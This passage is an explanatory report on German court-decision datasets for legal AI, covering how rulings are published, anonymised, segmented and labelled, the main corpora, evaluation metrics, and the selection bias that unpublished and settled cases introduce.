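# Court-decision datasets in legal AI: unrepresentative samples, unreliable labels and the risks of use in courts

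## Court decisions as data for legal AI

Legal AI is software that does some of the text work of lawyers and courts, such as finding earlier rulings, estimating how a dispute will end, identifying the arguments in a judgment and drafting documents. Much of it depends on a court-decision corpus, a machine-readable collection of court decisions that developers use to train an AI system, test it or supply it with material while it runs. The larger corpora hold hundreds of thousands of rulings, but even these may not accurately represent what courts do. They include only published rulings, and judges write the text of a ruling after they have decided the outcome. The labels that researchers attach to the text for training, such as "claim succeeded", can also be wrong or reflect interpretations on which trained lawyers disagree.

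How much harm this does depends on the system's task. Germany is a good place to study the problem because it has several public corpora whose creators documented how they built them.

### German courts and what they write

Germany has federal courts and courts of its 16 states (Länder), and the state courts carry most of the workload. The European e-Justice Portal's official overview, *National justice systems*, lists five branches: the ordinary courts, which hear civil and criminal cases, and separate labour, administrative, tax and social courts. The Federal Constitutional Court and the constitutional courts of the states are outside these branches.

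The ordinary courts have four levels, and a single civil dispute passes through at most three of them. In the local court (Amtsgericht), a single judge hears smaller claims. A nationwide reform raised the limit for these claims from €5,000 to €10,000 at the start of 2026 (Ministerium für Justiz und Verbraucherschutz Sachsen-Anhalt, *Bürgernahe und leistungsfähige Justiz in Sachsen-Anhalt*, 2026). Rental disputes start in the local court whatever the sum (European e-Justice Portal, *National ordinary courts*). The regional court (Landgericht) hears larger claims and appeals from the local courts. The higher regional court (Oberlandesgericht) hears appeals from the regional courts, and appeals from the local courts in family cases. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), the highest of the four, considers only points of law.

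German courts decide mainly in two forms. A judgment (Urteil) normally follows a hearing, while an order (Beschluss) is normally issued without one. Orders matter to anyone who works with the data, because they made up 51% of the 32,748 Bavarian decisions that Urchs, Mitrović and Granitzer collected in *Design and Implementation of German Legal Decision Corpora*.

Section 313 of the Code of Civil Procedure sets out the parts of a civil judgment. An invented case shows what each part contains. A tenant in Cologne finds mould in the flat and withholds €300 of rent a month for eight months. The landlord sues for the unpaid €2,400. The local court judge finds that the mould justified a reduction of only €200 a month, so the tenant still owes €800.

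The operative part, the Tenor, follows a heading that names the parties, their lawyers and the judge. In the Tenor, the court orders the tenant to pay €800, dismisses the rest of the claim, charges two thirds of the costs to the landlord, and declares the judgment provisionally enforceable. *Hinweise zur Lektüre von Urteilen*, TU Darmstadt's guide to reading judgments, notes that in principle only the Tenor becomes legally binding.

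Next come the facts (Tatbestand): the mould, the withheld rent, and what each side claims and asks for. EU-En4s' *Manual*, an EU-funded guide for people who enforce German judgments abroad, explains that judges put the undisputed facts in the present or simple past and the claimant's version in indirect speech. This convention helps human readers, but a machine can easily miss it. The law requires only a brief summary, with references to the written pleadings and hearing records for the details. The photographs of the mould and the surveyor's report therefore stay in the court file and aren't included when someone downloads the judgment.

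The last long part is the reasons (Entscheidungsgründe), where the judge explains why the amount is €200 and not €300. The law allows courts to leave out the facts or the reasons in certain cases. Some courts also drop the headings and number the parts "I." and "II.", which causes problems later.

### From the courtroom to the model

Once the judge has signed the Cologne ruling, it exists on paper and in the court's files. It becomes data only if the court releases it, and local courts release few of their rulings. In Bavaria, for example, the state publishes decisions on its website after the courts agree. Suppose the Cologne judge thinks the point about mould would be useful to others and passes the ruling on for publication.

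Someone then has to remove the names and the address. Open Legal Data (2019), a project that collects German decisions and laws and releases them in bulk, stated at its first release that the responsible court anonymises each decision. Bavaria gives this job to the commercial publisher C.H.Beck, whose staff also add keywords and a short summary, so a model trained on the whole Bavarian record learns partly from text written by the publisher's staff.

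A published ruling goes into a public database. Courts give the decisions they publish on their websites a standard European number, the ECLI, according to the European e-Justice Portal's German-language account of the system. A count of these numbers therefore covers only published decisions. Projects such as Open Legal Data copy the text from the database and store it with the court's city, branch and level of appeal. Errors can also enter at this stage. The sample record in the description of Open Legal Data's *Court Decisions Germany* is a ruling of the Cologne regional court with the date 13 November 2029 in its identifier. The true year is probably 2019, because the file number appears to end in 18, for 2018. Such an error could misplace the ruling when a developer sorts decisions by date.

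Developers receive each decision as a web page, and a program has to find where the Tenor ends and the facts begin. *Segmentation and Processing of German Court Decisions from Open Legal Data* (Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues, 2026) does this for 251,038 decisions with a short list of rules. The program looks for lines that consist only of a known heading: "Tenor", "Tatbestand", "Entscheidungsgründe" or "Gründe", including versions with spaces between the letters. Everything before the first such heading counts as Tenor. Orders usually have a single part called "Gründe", in which the program files section I under facts and section II under reasons. If "Gründe" has no subdivisions, all of it counts as reasons.

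To check the result, Darji and colleagues read 384 randomly drawn decisions and judged 97.4% correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 95.8% to 98.9%. That is a good result, but the test was fairly narrow, because a decision counted as correct if its parts did not overlap, even if some parts were missing. Only 57.5% of the decisions in the corpus have a Tenor, facts and reasons, and 34.6% have no separate facts, partly because many orders mix the facts into the reasons. The Tenor is the only part in 11,388 decisions. Some of these may really be that short, but the program would also file a whole ruling as Tenor if the court had written only "I." in place of "Tatbestand". Anyone who wants to train a model on facts alone loses about a third of the corpus, and probably a larger share of the orders than of the judgments.

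Next, a person or a program reads the Tenor of the mould case and labels it, perhaps as "claim partly succeeded". If the scheme offers only "succeeded" and "failed", somebody has to decide which label fits an award of €800 out of €2,400. The developer then divides the labelled decisions into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set for adjusting it, and a test set held back until the end. This division is often random, so a model may be trained on rulings from 2022 and tested on rulings from 2019. In practice the system will be used only on new cases, so some researchers divide the decisions by date instead.

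The final stage is use, for example when a tenant in Leipzig who also has mould asks a legal chatbot whether to withhold rent. The Cologne ruling may shape the answer, but the hundreds of mould cases that ended in a settlement or an unpublished judgment cannot, because the data doesn't include them.

### How researchers score a model

The plainest score is accuracy, the share of test items that a model gets right. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the others, and in legal data that happens all the time. Many researchers therefore report macro-F1. For each class (each possible label) they compute two numbers. Precision is the share of the model's guesses for that class that are right. Recall is the share of the true members of the class that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

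$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all classes, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. It runs from 0 to 1.

Urchs and colleagues had the sentences of 200 judgments sorted into four classes: conclusion, definition of a legal term, subsumption (the application of the rule to the facts) and other. About 53% of the sentences are subsumption, so a program that gives every sentence that label has an accuracy of 0.53. For subsumption, its precision is 0.53 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.69. For each of the other three classes, its F1 is 0 because it never finds any of their sentences. The average F1 across the four classes is therefore 0.17, the figure Urchs and colleagues report for this baseline. Their best models reached an average F1 of 0.70, with an accuracy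 of 0.77.

The same arithmetic applies to case outcomes. If landlords won nine out of ten cases in a test set, a program that always answered "landlord wins" would have an accuracy of 0.9 and a macro-F1 of 0.47. But if the test set has the wrong mix of cases, macro-F1 still measures performance only on that mix.

### The German corpora

The largest open collection comes from Open Legal Data. According to *May 2026 Dataset Available* (2026), it contains 423,941 decisions, 113,537 sections of law and 7.4 million citations, more than nine in ten of which point to statutes rather than other decisions. Open Legal Data also offers random samples of 1,000 and 10,000 decisions for quick trials, but these are drawn from the same corpus and inherit any imbalances in it.

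The corpus contains 56,361 decisions from federal courts, 67,410 from higher regional courts, 33,949 from regional courts and 13,495 from local courts, where every rental dispute begins. Local court decisions make up 3% of the corpus, and there are about a quarter as many of them as federal court decisions. The published tally gives no court level for the remaining 60% of the corpus. Most of these decisions presumably come from the specialised branches, since the code of procedure for the administrative courts is the most-cited law in the collection, slightly ahead of the Civil Code.

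The decisions are also unevenly spread across Germany's states. North Rhine-Westphalia supplies 168,057 decisions, or 40%, though only a little over a fifth of Germans live there. Bavaria, the second most populous state, is not among the five sources that Open Legal Data lists, the smallest of which has 24,757 decisions. If those five are the largest, as their order suggests, the platform holds fewer Bavarian decisions in 2026 than Urchs and colleagues found on the Bavarian state website in May 2020. The biggest corpus therefore seems to miss a good part of the decisions that courts publish.

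The segmented version by Darji and colleagues is much smaller because it derives from the October 2022 release of the same source. Although the corpus of Urchs and colleagues has "German" in its name, it comes entirely from 131 courts in Bavaria, with decisions going back to 2015. Administrative courts wrote 68% of it, so a model trained on it would be exposed to a great deal of public law but few tenancy cases.

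Other datasets each cover a single federal court. Fobbe's *Corpus der Entscheidungen des Bundesgerichtshofs* (2023) contains decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, and similar sets exist for the federal constitutional, administrative, tax, labour and patent courts. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025), a collection of openly licensed text for training language models, includes eight such sets and a copy of Open Legal Data. By the paper's rounded figures, the eight sets hold about 200,000 documents and Open Legal Data about 230,000. Close to half of the court decisions in the collection therefore come from dedicated federal-court sets, not counting the federal decisions in Open Legal Data.

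Researchers with more specialised purposes tend to use decisions from higher courts. *CourtPressGER* (Nagl, Elganayni and colleagues, 2025) pairs 6,432 decisions from Germany's six highest courts with the press releases that the courts wrote about them. Its sample is also limited to decisions that a press office thought worth announcing. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (Ringe, 2026) uses 28 decisions, all from the official reports of the Federal Constitutional Court.

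| Corpus | Decisions | Courts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Legal Data, May 2026 | 423,941 | All levels; 13% federal, 3% local | General research, search, training text |
| Darji and colleagues | 251,038 | As above, October 2022 release | Separating Tenor, facts and reasons |
| Federal-court sets in Gienapp and colleagues | About 200,000 | Federal courts only | Training text for language models |
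| Urchs and colleagues | 32,748, of which 200 labelled | 131 Bavarian courts | Analysis of legal writing |
| Nagl and colleagues | 6,432 | Six highest courts only | Writing press releases |
| Ringe | 28 | Federal Constitutional Court only | Testing the analysis of arguments |

Half of the rows contain no state court. The third row includes the Federal Patent Court, which is a federal court but not a highest one, while the other courts in that row are the highest in their fields. There are decent reasons to use the highest courts, which publish more, write at length and settle questions that lawyers care about. The Constitutional Court is the right court for a study of constitutional reasoning, but it is a poor source for a tool that advises tenants because it is far removed from the courts that hear ordinary tenancy disputes.

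### Four uses of the same texts

For **outcome prediction**, the developer trains a model on many thousands of decisions like the mould case, using the facts as the question and the result in the Tenor as the answer, and then tests it on decisions it has not seen. In real use, however, the input is the tenant's own account or a lawyer's file, from before any judge has written about the case. The mix of cases and the labels both matter a great deal because the model learns from them how often and under what circumstances claims succeed.

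**Search** uses decisions mainly as material to look up when someone runs a query. The Cologne ruling doesn't need a label for this, but it has to be in the database and the program has to find it when someone asks about mould. Many systems now pass the rulings they find to a language model, which writes an answer from them (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Darji and colleagues are building such a system on their segmented corpus, with separate indexes for the reasons and for other parts, because a search that mixes a court's reasoning with the history of the case can return false matches. Open Legal Data's *OLDP MCP Server* connects AI assistants such as Claude to its decisions without a login.

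Decisions also serve as test data for search. Darji and colleagues describe GerDaLIR, a benchmark that links 123,000 query passages to 131,000 documents through the citations between decisions. This is a neat approach because the judges have in effect already supplied the answers, but a search system gets no credit for finding a relevant ruling that no judge cited.

**Analysis of legal arguments** examines how a court reasoned rather than who won. Ringe's benchmark tests whether language models can recognise four classical ways of interpreting a statute: from the meaning of its words, from its place among other provisions, from what the legislator intended, and from its purpose and underlying principles. These can be hard to tell apart when a sentence is read without its context. For example, the Constitutional Court notes in one sentence that section 46 of the Federal Electoral Act provides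 for the loss of a seat when there is a "redetermination" of the election result. This is an argument from the structure of the statute, because the previous sentence concerns section 37 and the court brings in section 46 to explain it. Read alone, the sentence looks like an argument from wording because it quotes a word.

Four language models reached mean F1 scores between 70.4 and 79.2 out of 100 on seven yes-or-no tasks of this kind. Ringe tested each task separately, giving the models correct input from the earlier steps. Errors would accumulate if a model worked through a whole decision, so scores should be lower.

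The Czech study *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) also trains models on labelled arguments. It split its labelled decisions into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, with similar proportions of courts and labels in each. It added 300,511 unlabelled decisions so that the models could learn the language of the courts before training on the labels. About three quarters of these come from the country's Supreme Court and Supreme Administrative Court, so the skew towards the highest courts also appears outside Germany.

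In **text generation**, developers mostly use court decisions as ordinary training text. Open Legal Data's *Legal Research* lists a series of language models trained partly on its decisions, including an early German model, deepset's German BERT, which used 2.4 gigabytes of them. Court decisions are a small part of general collections, making up less than 2% of the 154.56 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the one that Gienapp and colleagues assembled. A model trained on such a collection can reproduce the style of a German judgment, but most of its information about tenants, for example, may come from newspapers and discussion pages.

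The other way is to train a model to produce one kind of text, with the decision as input and a human-written text as the target output. Nagl and colleagues did this for press releases, with 4,643 pairs for training, 744 for validation and 1,045 for testing. They split the pairs by date because press office staff change over the years, and a random split would have let the models learn the habits of the people who wrote the test releases. Three annotators, one of them a licensed attorney, ranked the results for 14 cases and put the courts' own releases first. The strongest model was GPT-4o, which is now old, so the ranking is weak evidence of what current models can do. The dataset can still be used to test newer models, but only on explaining rulings of the highest courts.

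## Which German decisions are published

All of these corpora depend on a judge's decision, at the end of a case, about whether anyone outside it needs to read the ruling. Judges get little guidance on this. The Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit reviewed the practice for Germany's freedom-of-information commissioners in *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026). Most states and the federal government told it they see no room for rules on what to publish, often citing judicial independence. Some courts have internal guidelines, but they are not binding.

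### The duty to publish

In 1997, however, the Federal Administrative Court held in a dispute over tax court decisions that courts have a legal duty to publish any decision worth publishing (veröffentlichungswürdig). It derived this duty directly from the constitution. The judges considered publishing decisions comparable to promulgating statutes, because decisions give statutes their concrete meaning and develop the law. People need to know roughly how a lawsuit might end before they start one, and they need to see where the case law is heading if they want parliament to correct it. The court added that a statute on the subject would only clarify existing law.

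Courts judge whether a decision is worth publishing by the actual or presumed interest of the public and of people who may go to court over similar matters. A ruling can qualify even if it only applies settled law to facts that have had little attention so far, and even if the judge found the answer obvious. A judge could justify publishing the Cologne mould judgment because many tenants would like to know what a mouldy flat is worth, or withhold it because mould has already had enough attention. Pingen and Steger note in *Unter der Lupe* (2023) that nobody has defined "worth publishing" any further, so the choice remains in the courts' discretion.

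The 1997 ruling also requires the court's administrative staff to add decisions of evident public interest that the judges did not select, and to produce a version without names.

Two later rulings widened the duty to publish. In 2015 the Federal Constitutional Court called the duty generally accepted and applied it to the lower courts too, especially the higher-ranking ones. It also included rulings that are still open to appeal, so a database can contain judgments that another court later overturned. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice held that sending anonymised copies of civil rulings to people not involved in the case is part of the courts' public task of publishing and is not governed by the stricter rules on inspecting case files. Courts may also send out rulings they don't consider worth publishing, because a request is normally evidence of public interest in itself.

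Criminal judgments are harder to get. In 2018 the same court held that outsiders' access to them depends solely on section 475 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which requires applicants to show a legitimate interest. This is a serious obstacle for researchers who want thousands of judgments.

A recent case suggests that the duty to publish can still apply in criminal cases. In April 2026, on application by a magazine editor and author, the Schleswig Administrative Court ordered the Flensburg Regional Court to publish an order that had opened part of a criminal trial. The regional court's order wasn't final. Journalists risk prosecution if they print such a document themselves, and the administrative court treated this as a reason to put it in a public database. Burhoff (2026), in *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen*, welcomed the ruling but wondered whether the state would accept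 it.

Germany has no general statute requiring courts to publish their decisions, only some narrow special provisions. For example, when the Constitutional Court strikes down a statute, the Federal Law Gazette has to print only the operative part of the decision. French law, by contrast, has required free publication of all decisions of the ordinary courts since 2016, according to *Open Data in der Justiz*, a September 2026 paper by Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry.

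### How many decisions courts publish

The most useful recent count comes from SWR Data Lab, the data team of a public broadcaster in south-west Germany. It calculated the share of rulings from 2023 and 2024 that appeared in the states' own databases. The count covers the regional courts, the administrative courts and the higher courts above them, but excludes the local courts and all criminal, labour and tax cases.

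In the slides *Open Data in der Rechtswissenschaft*, Hamann (2020) compiles four figures from different sources for the share of decisions published: 0.25% for 1971, 0.24% for 1987, 0.34% for 2000 and 0.53% for 2017. The 2017 figure comes from the official statistical yearbook and a query in juris, a commercial database. The slides carry the title of Hamann's 2021 article, *Der blinde Fleck* ("The blind spot"). Bitkom cites the article, which covers the ordinary courts, for the finding that the order of magnitude has barely changed since the 1970s. That is a fair description, although the share doubled, from one decision in 400 to about one in 190.

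| Decisions counted | Period | Share published |
|---|---|---|
| All courts in the SWR count | 2023–2024 | About 3.5% |
| Regional courts, civil cases | 2023–2024 | About 1.3% |
| Higher regional courts | 2023–2024 | 8.2% |
| Higher administrative courts | 2023–2024 | 67.3% |
| Hamann's latest count | 2017 | 0.53% |
| Criminal judgments at first instance (Hamann) | 2015–2016 | 0.028% |

The figures of 3.5% and 0.53% are compatible because they are shares of different totals. SWR left out the local courts, which decide a great many small cases and publish few of them, and included the higher administrative courts, which publish most of theirs. The share for all German courts would be well below 3.5%.

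People who write about German legal data often say that courts publish "about 1%" of their decisions, which is likely about twice the true share for German decisions as a whole but far too low for the higher administrative courts. The figure probably began as an upper limit. A 2019 Open Legal Data slide gave "<1%", which fits all four of Hamann's figures, and people seem to have dropped the "less than" later. The SWR figure for civil cases in the regional courts also rounds to 1%, but it covers only one type of court.

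The differences between courts matter more for a corpus than the average publication rate. According to the SWR figures, a ruling of a higher administrative court is about fifty times as likely to reach a database as a civil ruling of a regional court. Individual courts of first instance publish between 0% and 25.7% of their rulings. Among the states, Bavaria publishes the largest share, at 5.6%, nearly four times the 1.5% in Rhineland-Palatinate, which publishes the smallest, although Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit calls the differences between states slight. Open Legal Data's corpus nevertheless seems to cover Bavaria thinly.

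All of these percentages are less certain than they look. In some places nobody knows how many decisions the courts make. There is also some doubt about whether SWR counted all decisions or only judgments, because Bitkom describes the figures as shares of decisions and the Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit describes them as shares of judgments. The difference can be large. If a court issued 100 judgments and 100 orders, and published ten of the judgments and two of the orders, it would have published 10% of its judgments but only 6% of its decisions. It is also debatable whether the total should include orders that merely record that a party has withdrawn its claim.

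This problem could most affect the 67.3% figure for the higher administrative courts. If SWR counted only judgments, it left out these courts' orders refusing leave to appeal, and the publication rate for all their decisions is probably much lower.

The Ministerium der Justiz Nordrhein-Westfalen told the state parliament in *Erhöhung der Quote veröffentlichter Gerichtsurteile zur Nutzbarmachung für KI* (2026) that it doesn't know what percentage of judgments North Rhine-Westphalia's courts publish. It does know that they added 8,207 decisions to the state's database in 2022 and 9,075 in 2024. In February 2026 the database held 210,406 decisions, of which 116,299 were judgments. Open Legal Data's corpus has 168,057 decisions from the state, equal to about four fifths of the database's total. The state's large share of the corpus therefore reflects the size of its database more than how much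 its citizens litigate.

### The Constitutional Court's blank sheets

Germany's supreme federal courts appear to be an exception, because the Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit reports that they already publish every decision that comes with reasons. That does not cover the decisions a court issues without giving reasons.

The Federal Constitutional Court does this in most of its cases. Nearly all are constitutional complaints, which individuals, companies or municipalities bring when they believe the state has violated their rights. Panels of three justices, called chambers, sort through the complaints, and a unanimous chamber may reject one without giving reasons. German lawyers say the complainant has received a "blank sheet". *The Blank Sheet* (Engel, 2025) compares the 8,888 rulings from 1998 to 2024 on the court's website with the number of cases the court decided. The published share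 was below 10% in every year and may have been little more than 3% in some.

Engel had collected the rulings for other research and worried that the court was holding some back. Justice Susanne Baer explained in an interview that in more than 99% of the unpublished cases, the court had given no reasons that it could publish. Former clerks told Engel that a written opinion exists on every case and that all three justices read it before they decide, but the court keeps these opinions strictly confidential. The most convincing explanation Engel heard for not giving reasons is that the justices then have to agree only on the result, which makes compromise easier.

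The court may leave out the reasons only when it rejects a complaint, so the missing rulings are rejections. A developer who downloads the whole website gets nearly all of the successful complaints but only a small share of the rejected ones. Complaints therefore succeed far more often in the data than in reality.

The published rejections are not a random selection either. The number of published family law rulings fell sharply when responsibility for the field passed from one justice to another in 2011, and rose again when a third justice took over in 2018. Engel found similar jumps in other fields, but no consistent pattern favouring any political party's nominees. Engel thinks personal style is the most likely cause, but stresses that the data can't prove it because nobody can study the reasons for rulings issued without any. In the US federal appeals courts, by contrast, the parties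 receive reasons even for unpublished rulings, and the courts normally post the texts online.

### Why the other courts publish so little

The Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit also collected reasons for the low rates through a short questionnaire and some telephone calls. It warns that this was not a scientific study, so the answers are best read as the justice system's account of itself.

The most common answer was a lack of staff. Before a judgment can go online, somebody has to remove the names, check the result twice and prepare the file, and a judge has to release it. Some courts also write a headnote, a short summary of the legal point. For a long judgment, the two checks alone can take up to three hours. Courts also worry that readers will still recognise the parties, or that so much has to be removed that the text no longer makes sense.

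Many judges also think that first-instance rulings don't deserve publication. They see these rulings as daily business, or as part of a mass of near-identical lawsuits, in which they apply law that the highest courts settled long ago. A widespread view is that such rulings can't contribute to the development of the law. This is hard to reconcile with the 1997 test, which is based on what readers want to know and expressly allows for cases that the judge found easy. Routine rulings are also the data needed for a model that is supposed to estimate how ordinary disputes end.

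Another argument, that readers can infer the first ruling from the decision on appeal, holds only if somebody appeals. The legal scholar Heese (2021) observes that whole areas of law now rarely reach the higher regional courts, let alone the Federal Court of Justice. In some fields the parties mainly litigate over interim relief, and those cases can never reach the Federal Court of Justice. Lawyers are then often unsure of the law even where the lower courts have probably decided many similar cases and clearly favored one outcome. A corpus built from appeal decisions would have gaps in the same areas of law.

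Some courts answered that they publish whatever people request, and that this covers everything the public could be interested in. In some states, requests are the main reason decisions go online. North Rhine-Westphalia encourages this by treating as many requests as possible as requests for publication, including those from people who only wanted a copy for themselves. This is a sensible way to publish more rulings, but people can request only rulings they have heard of, so the method favours cases that made the news or that a lawyer wanted to show to colleagues.

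Pingen and Steger met this difficulty when collecting German rulings that involve antisemitism. They searched databases for a list of keywords, which misses any ruling that contains none of them. The search led them to a Federal Court of Justice decision on a dispute from the early 1950s, and they then went through public authorities and archives to learn the full story. They also note that databases usually receive shortened decisions, which lack some of the context that a keyword search depends on.

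Finally, a published decision isn't always free to use. In 2019 Open Legal Data complained that decisions often appeared only behind the paywalls of commercial publishers. By 2026 the Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit found such exclusive arrangements in only two states, and only for part of their decisions. But some courts still require their express consent for commercial use, so a company training a model would have to ask for it.

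### Software that removes names

If anonymisation takes up so much time, software that does it should lead to more publication, and several states are trying this. The idea for JANO (short for "Justiz ANOnym") came from the regional court in Hanau in 2023, according to Hessen's *Präsentation des Projektes JANO* (2026), and Hessen and Baden-Württemberg have developed it together since 2024. The program finds names and other identifying details in a ruling, groups those that belong together and suggests blacking them out or replacing them, but a human makes the final decision. Courts in both states have used it for civil cases since December 2025, and versions for other branches are due to follow. It is also meant to supply training data for the courts' own AI systems.

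Bavaria and Lower Saxony have their own anonymisation tool, ALeKS, which also drafts headnotes. In May 2026 Bavaria started "Projekt 50k", a plan to anonymise and publish 50,000 decisions over the coming years. ALeKS produces a first version, and special offices at the higher regional courts check it. At three hours each, anonymising them all by hand would take one person more than 90 years of full-time work, though not every decision takes that long. If the headnotes are published, some of the text in future corpora will come from a language model, and developers will want to filter it out.

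Bitkom writes that anonymisation is no longer a reason not to publish decisions, because in routine work the software finds more of the identifying details than people do. It gives no figures to support this, and its members would profit from the additional data. Berlin, Hamburg and Rhineland-Palatinate are sceptical, partly because of earlier trials. They told the Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit that staff still have to read every decision in full and that the software saves too little time to justify its cost.

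The best evidence so far comes from North Rhine-Westphalia, and it partly supports the sceptics. All of the state's courts have had an anonymisation tool since March 2023, and the ministry says they use it intensively. Yet the number of newly published decisions was only 11% higher in 2024 than in 2022. The tool is older than JANO and ALeKS and may be less capable. Judges may also see no point in publishing routine rulings, even if doing so has become easier.

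Removing the names from a ruling doesn't make it strictly anonymous. heise online's *Anonymization error* notes that insiders can recognise the parties from the facts of the case, but that a ruling without those facts would be largely useless. Courts therefore aim for a compromise that removes some detail and leaves some risk that the parties will be recognised.

Language models could increase that risk, because they can match the facts of a ruling with information from other sources. *Anonymity at Risk* (2023) tested this on Swiss rulings. The researchers had models guess the names of the people involved, scored the guesses by how closely they matched the real names, and checked the promising ones by hand. They concluded that large-scale identification was not feasible without a lot of money and expertise. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) also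 describes the risk as low for well-anonymised Swiss cases but mentions a possible future threat.

The Swiss result is only mildly reassuring for German courts, because their rulings follow different anonymisation rules and the tested models date from 2023. Current models contain more information and can search the web, so the experiment would need repeating, preferably on German decisions. The AnGer research project is studying the technical and legal limits of automatic anonymisation in Germany.

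Anyone who copies a court's database also copies its mistakes. openJur, a free, donation-funded collection, had copied a Berlin ruling from May 2022 in which the court had failed to remove all identifying details. Readers could identify a lawyer and learn that he was in financial trouble and that creditors were enforcing claims against him. The lawyer noticed almost a year later and complained. openJur removed his name within 20 minutes, but he still sued for damages and an injunction.

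In May 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled in favour of openJur. It held that anyone who copies a ruling from an official database may trust that the issuing court has done its job, and has to act only after learning of a problem. It also rejected the claims under data protection law, because openJur works journalistically by requesting rulings, choosing which ones to publish and writing its own headnotes. The lawyer could still appeal.

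The judgment helps free databases more than it helps AI developers. A company that downloads a whole database and feeds it into a model makes no such editorial choices, so it could hardly rely on the journalism argument. It might invoke the exception for scientific purposes, which the court also thought applied to openJur. A quick correction would also be difficult. openJur could delete the name from its website in minutes, but the name would remain in every bulk copy made before then, and possibly in models trained on those copies.

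### Whether more decisions would make a better sample

Bavaria's 50,000 decisions will outnumber the 32,748 that Urchs and colleagues found on the state's website in 2020, but they will be just as unrepresentative if judges keep submitting whatever they find interesting. If the courts instead published every judgment from a few places over a year, or drew case numbers at random, a developer would learn more about ordinary disputes from a few thousand decisions than from 50,000 hand-picked ones.

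Some of the growth in published decisions will come from the federal courts, which are already well covered. The federal government is testing a new portal that is to publish all recorded federal court decisions in full, along with a selection from the states. This will help people searching for leading cases but won't add much about tenants.

Others worry about the volume of decisions. The law professor Meyer (2026) accepts in *Öffentlicher Zugang zu Gerichtsurteilen* that a model could find patterns in thousands of rulings that mean little individually. But overworked judges often write just enough to settle the dispute before them, and Meyer fears that the carefully argued leading decisions will get lost among these rulings. Meyer doesn't oppose wider publication but wants a way to ensure that only valuable decisions go into the systems.

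Filtering for well-reasoned rulings makes sense for a search engine or a drafting tool, where a good argument is more useful than a typical one. For outcome prediction it would be a mistake, because it would bring back the selection that full publication was supposed to end. It is more sensible to publish every decision, label the leading cases and let each developer filter for the task. Pingen and Steger report a similar proposal from the legal scholar Eberstaller, who suggests highlighting and search filters to address the fear of overload.

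The Ministerium der Justiz Nordrhein-Westfalen says that more rulings would help developers adapt existing language models to legal work, but that many of those rulings would apply law that has since changed. For example, claims for €7,000 normally went to the regional court before 2026, but under the new limit for the local courts they now start in the local court. A model trained on tens of thousands of older rulings and a handful of new ones may well direct the claimant to the wrong court.

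Only a statute could take the choice of what to publish away from judges entirely. In January 2025, a civil procedure reform commission set up by the federal and state justice ministers called for a duty to publish civil decisions. It considered reliable anonymisation software essential for this. In May 2026 the federal justice ministry was still examining whether to propose such a duty, and no general duty existed in Germany as of September. Bitkom wants to go further than the commission and cover every decision that ends a case, at all levels and in all branches. That would include the local courts and the routine rulings that judges now leave out. Settlements would still be missing because the parties end the case themselves, without a court decision.

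## How unpublished cases distort a model

A corpus leaves out more than settled disputes. Some tenants put up with mould and pay the full rent, so their complaints never reach a court. Judges decide some cases without giving written reasons, the losers appeal in only a few, and the courts publish only a small share of the remaining decisions.

Missing cases cause selection bias when a case's chance of entering the corpus depends on its outcome or subject. Cases missing at random do little harm, because a random 1% of rulings would resemble the other 99%, and a model trained on it would only have fewer examples.

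### From a dispute to a published ruling

*Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (Siegelman and Donohue, 1990) estimates how many employment discrimination cases in US federal courts reach each stage from filing to publication. Of every 100 cases that employees file, judges decide between 40 and 60, and the parties settle or drop the rest. Judges write a decision in about 35 and submit 12 to 22 of these for publication. Nearly all of those then appear in LEXIS, a commercial database. These rough figures come from several sources, but they suggest that settlement removes more cases than the judges' choice of what to publish.

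A judge may publish a ruling on a preliminary question, such as whether employees can sue as a group, and the parties may settle afterwards. So a published ruling doesn't always show how the case ended.

A corpus from a high court contains only disputes that someone thought worth appealing. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) covers more than 85,000 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which it describes as hearing only the most controversial cases. The court dismissed 77% of these appeals. This rate does not show how ordinary Swiss lawsuits end, because the people who appealed had normally already lost at least part of their case.

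Researchers may also remove cases themselves. Niklaus and his co-authors left out appeals that the court had rejected as inadmissible or written off, for example after a settlement, because a model can't infer those results from the facts. They also left out appeals with mixed results. This reduced the dataset from 141,607 decisions to 85,268. Appeals labelled as successful make up 23% of the smaller set but would make up 14% of the larger one. Removing these cases makes sense for comparing models, but a model trained on the smaller set would give too hopeful an estimate to a lawyer who isn't sure whether an appeal is admissible.

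### Which disputes settle

In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein proposed a model of which disputes reach trial. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains the model and reviews four decades of attempts to test it.

Priest and Klein place every dispute on a line according to how badly the defendant behaved. The legal standard is a point on this line, and the claimant wins every case that lies on or beyond it. Neither side knows exactly where its own case lies. Each makes an estimate with some random error, and works out from it how likely the claimant is to win. They go to trial only if

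$$P_c - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J},$$

where $P_c$ is the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning, $P_d$ is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, $C$ is what a trial would cost both sides together, $S$ is what a settlement would cost them, and $J$ is the sum in dispute.

Suppose the dispute is about €10,000 and a trial would cost the two sides €3,000 more than a settlement. They will go to trial only if the claimant's estimate of the claimant's chance of winning is more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant's. A claimant who thinks the case lies exactly at the legal standard sees a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant places the case one standard deviation lower on the line, the defendant gives the claimant a 16% chance. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If both sides instead place the case two standard deviations further in the defendant's favour,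 the claimant sees a chance of about 2% and the defendant one of about 0.1%. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but the gap is now only about 2 points, so they settle.

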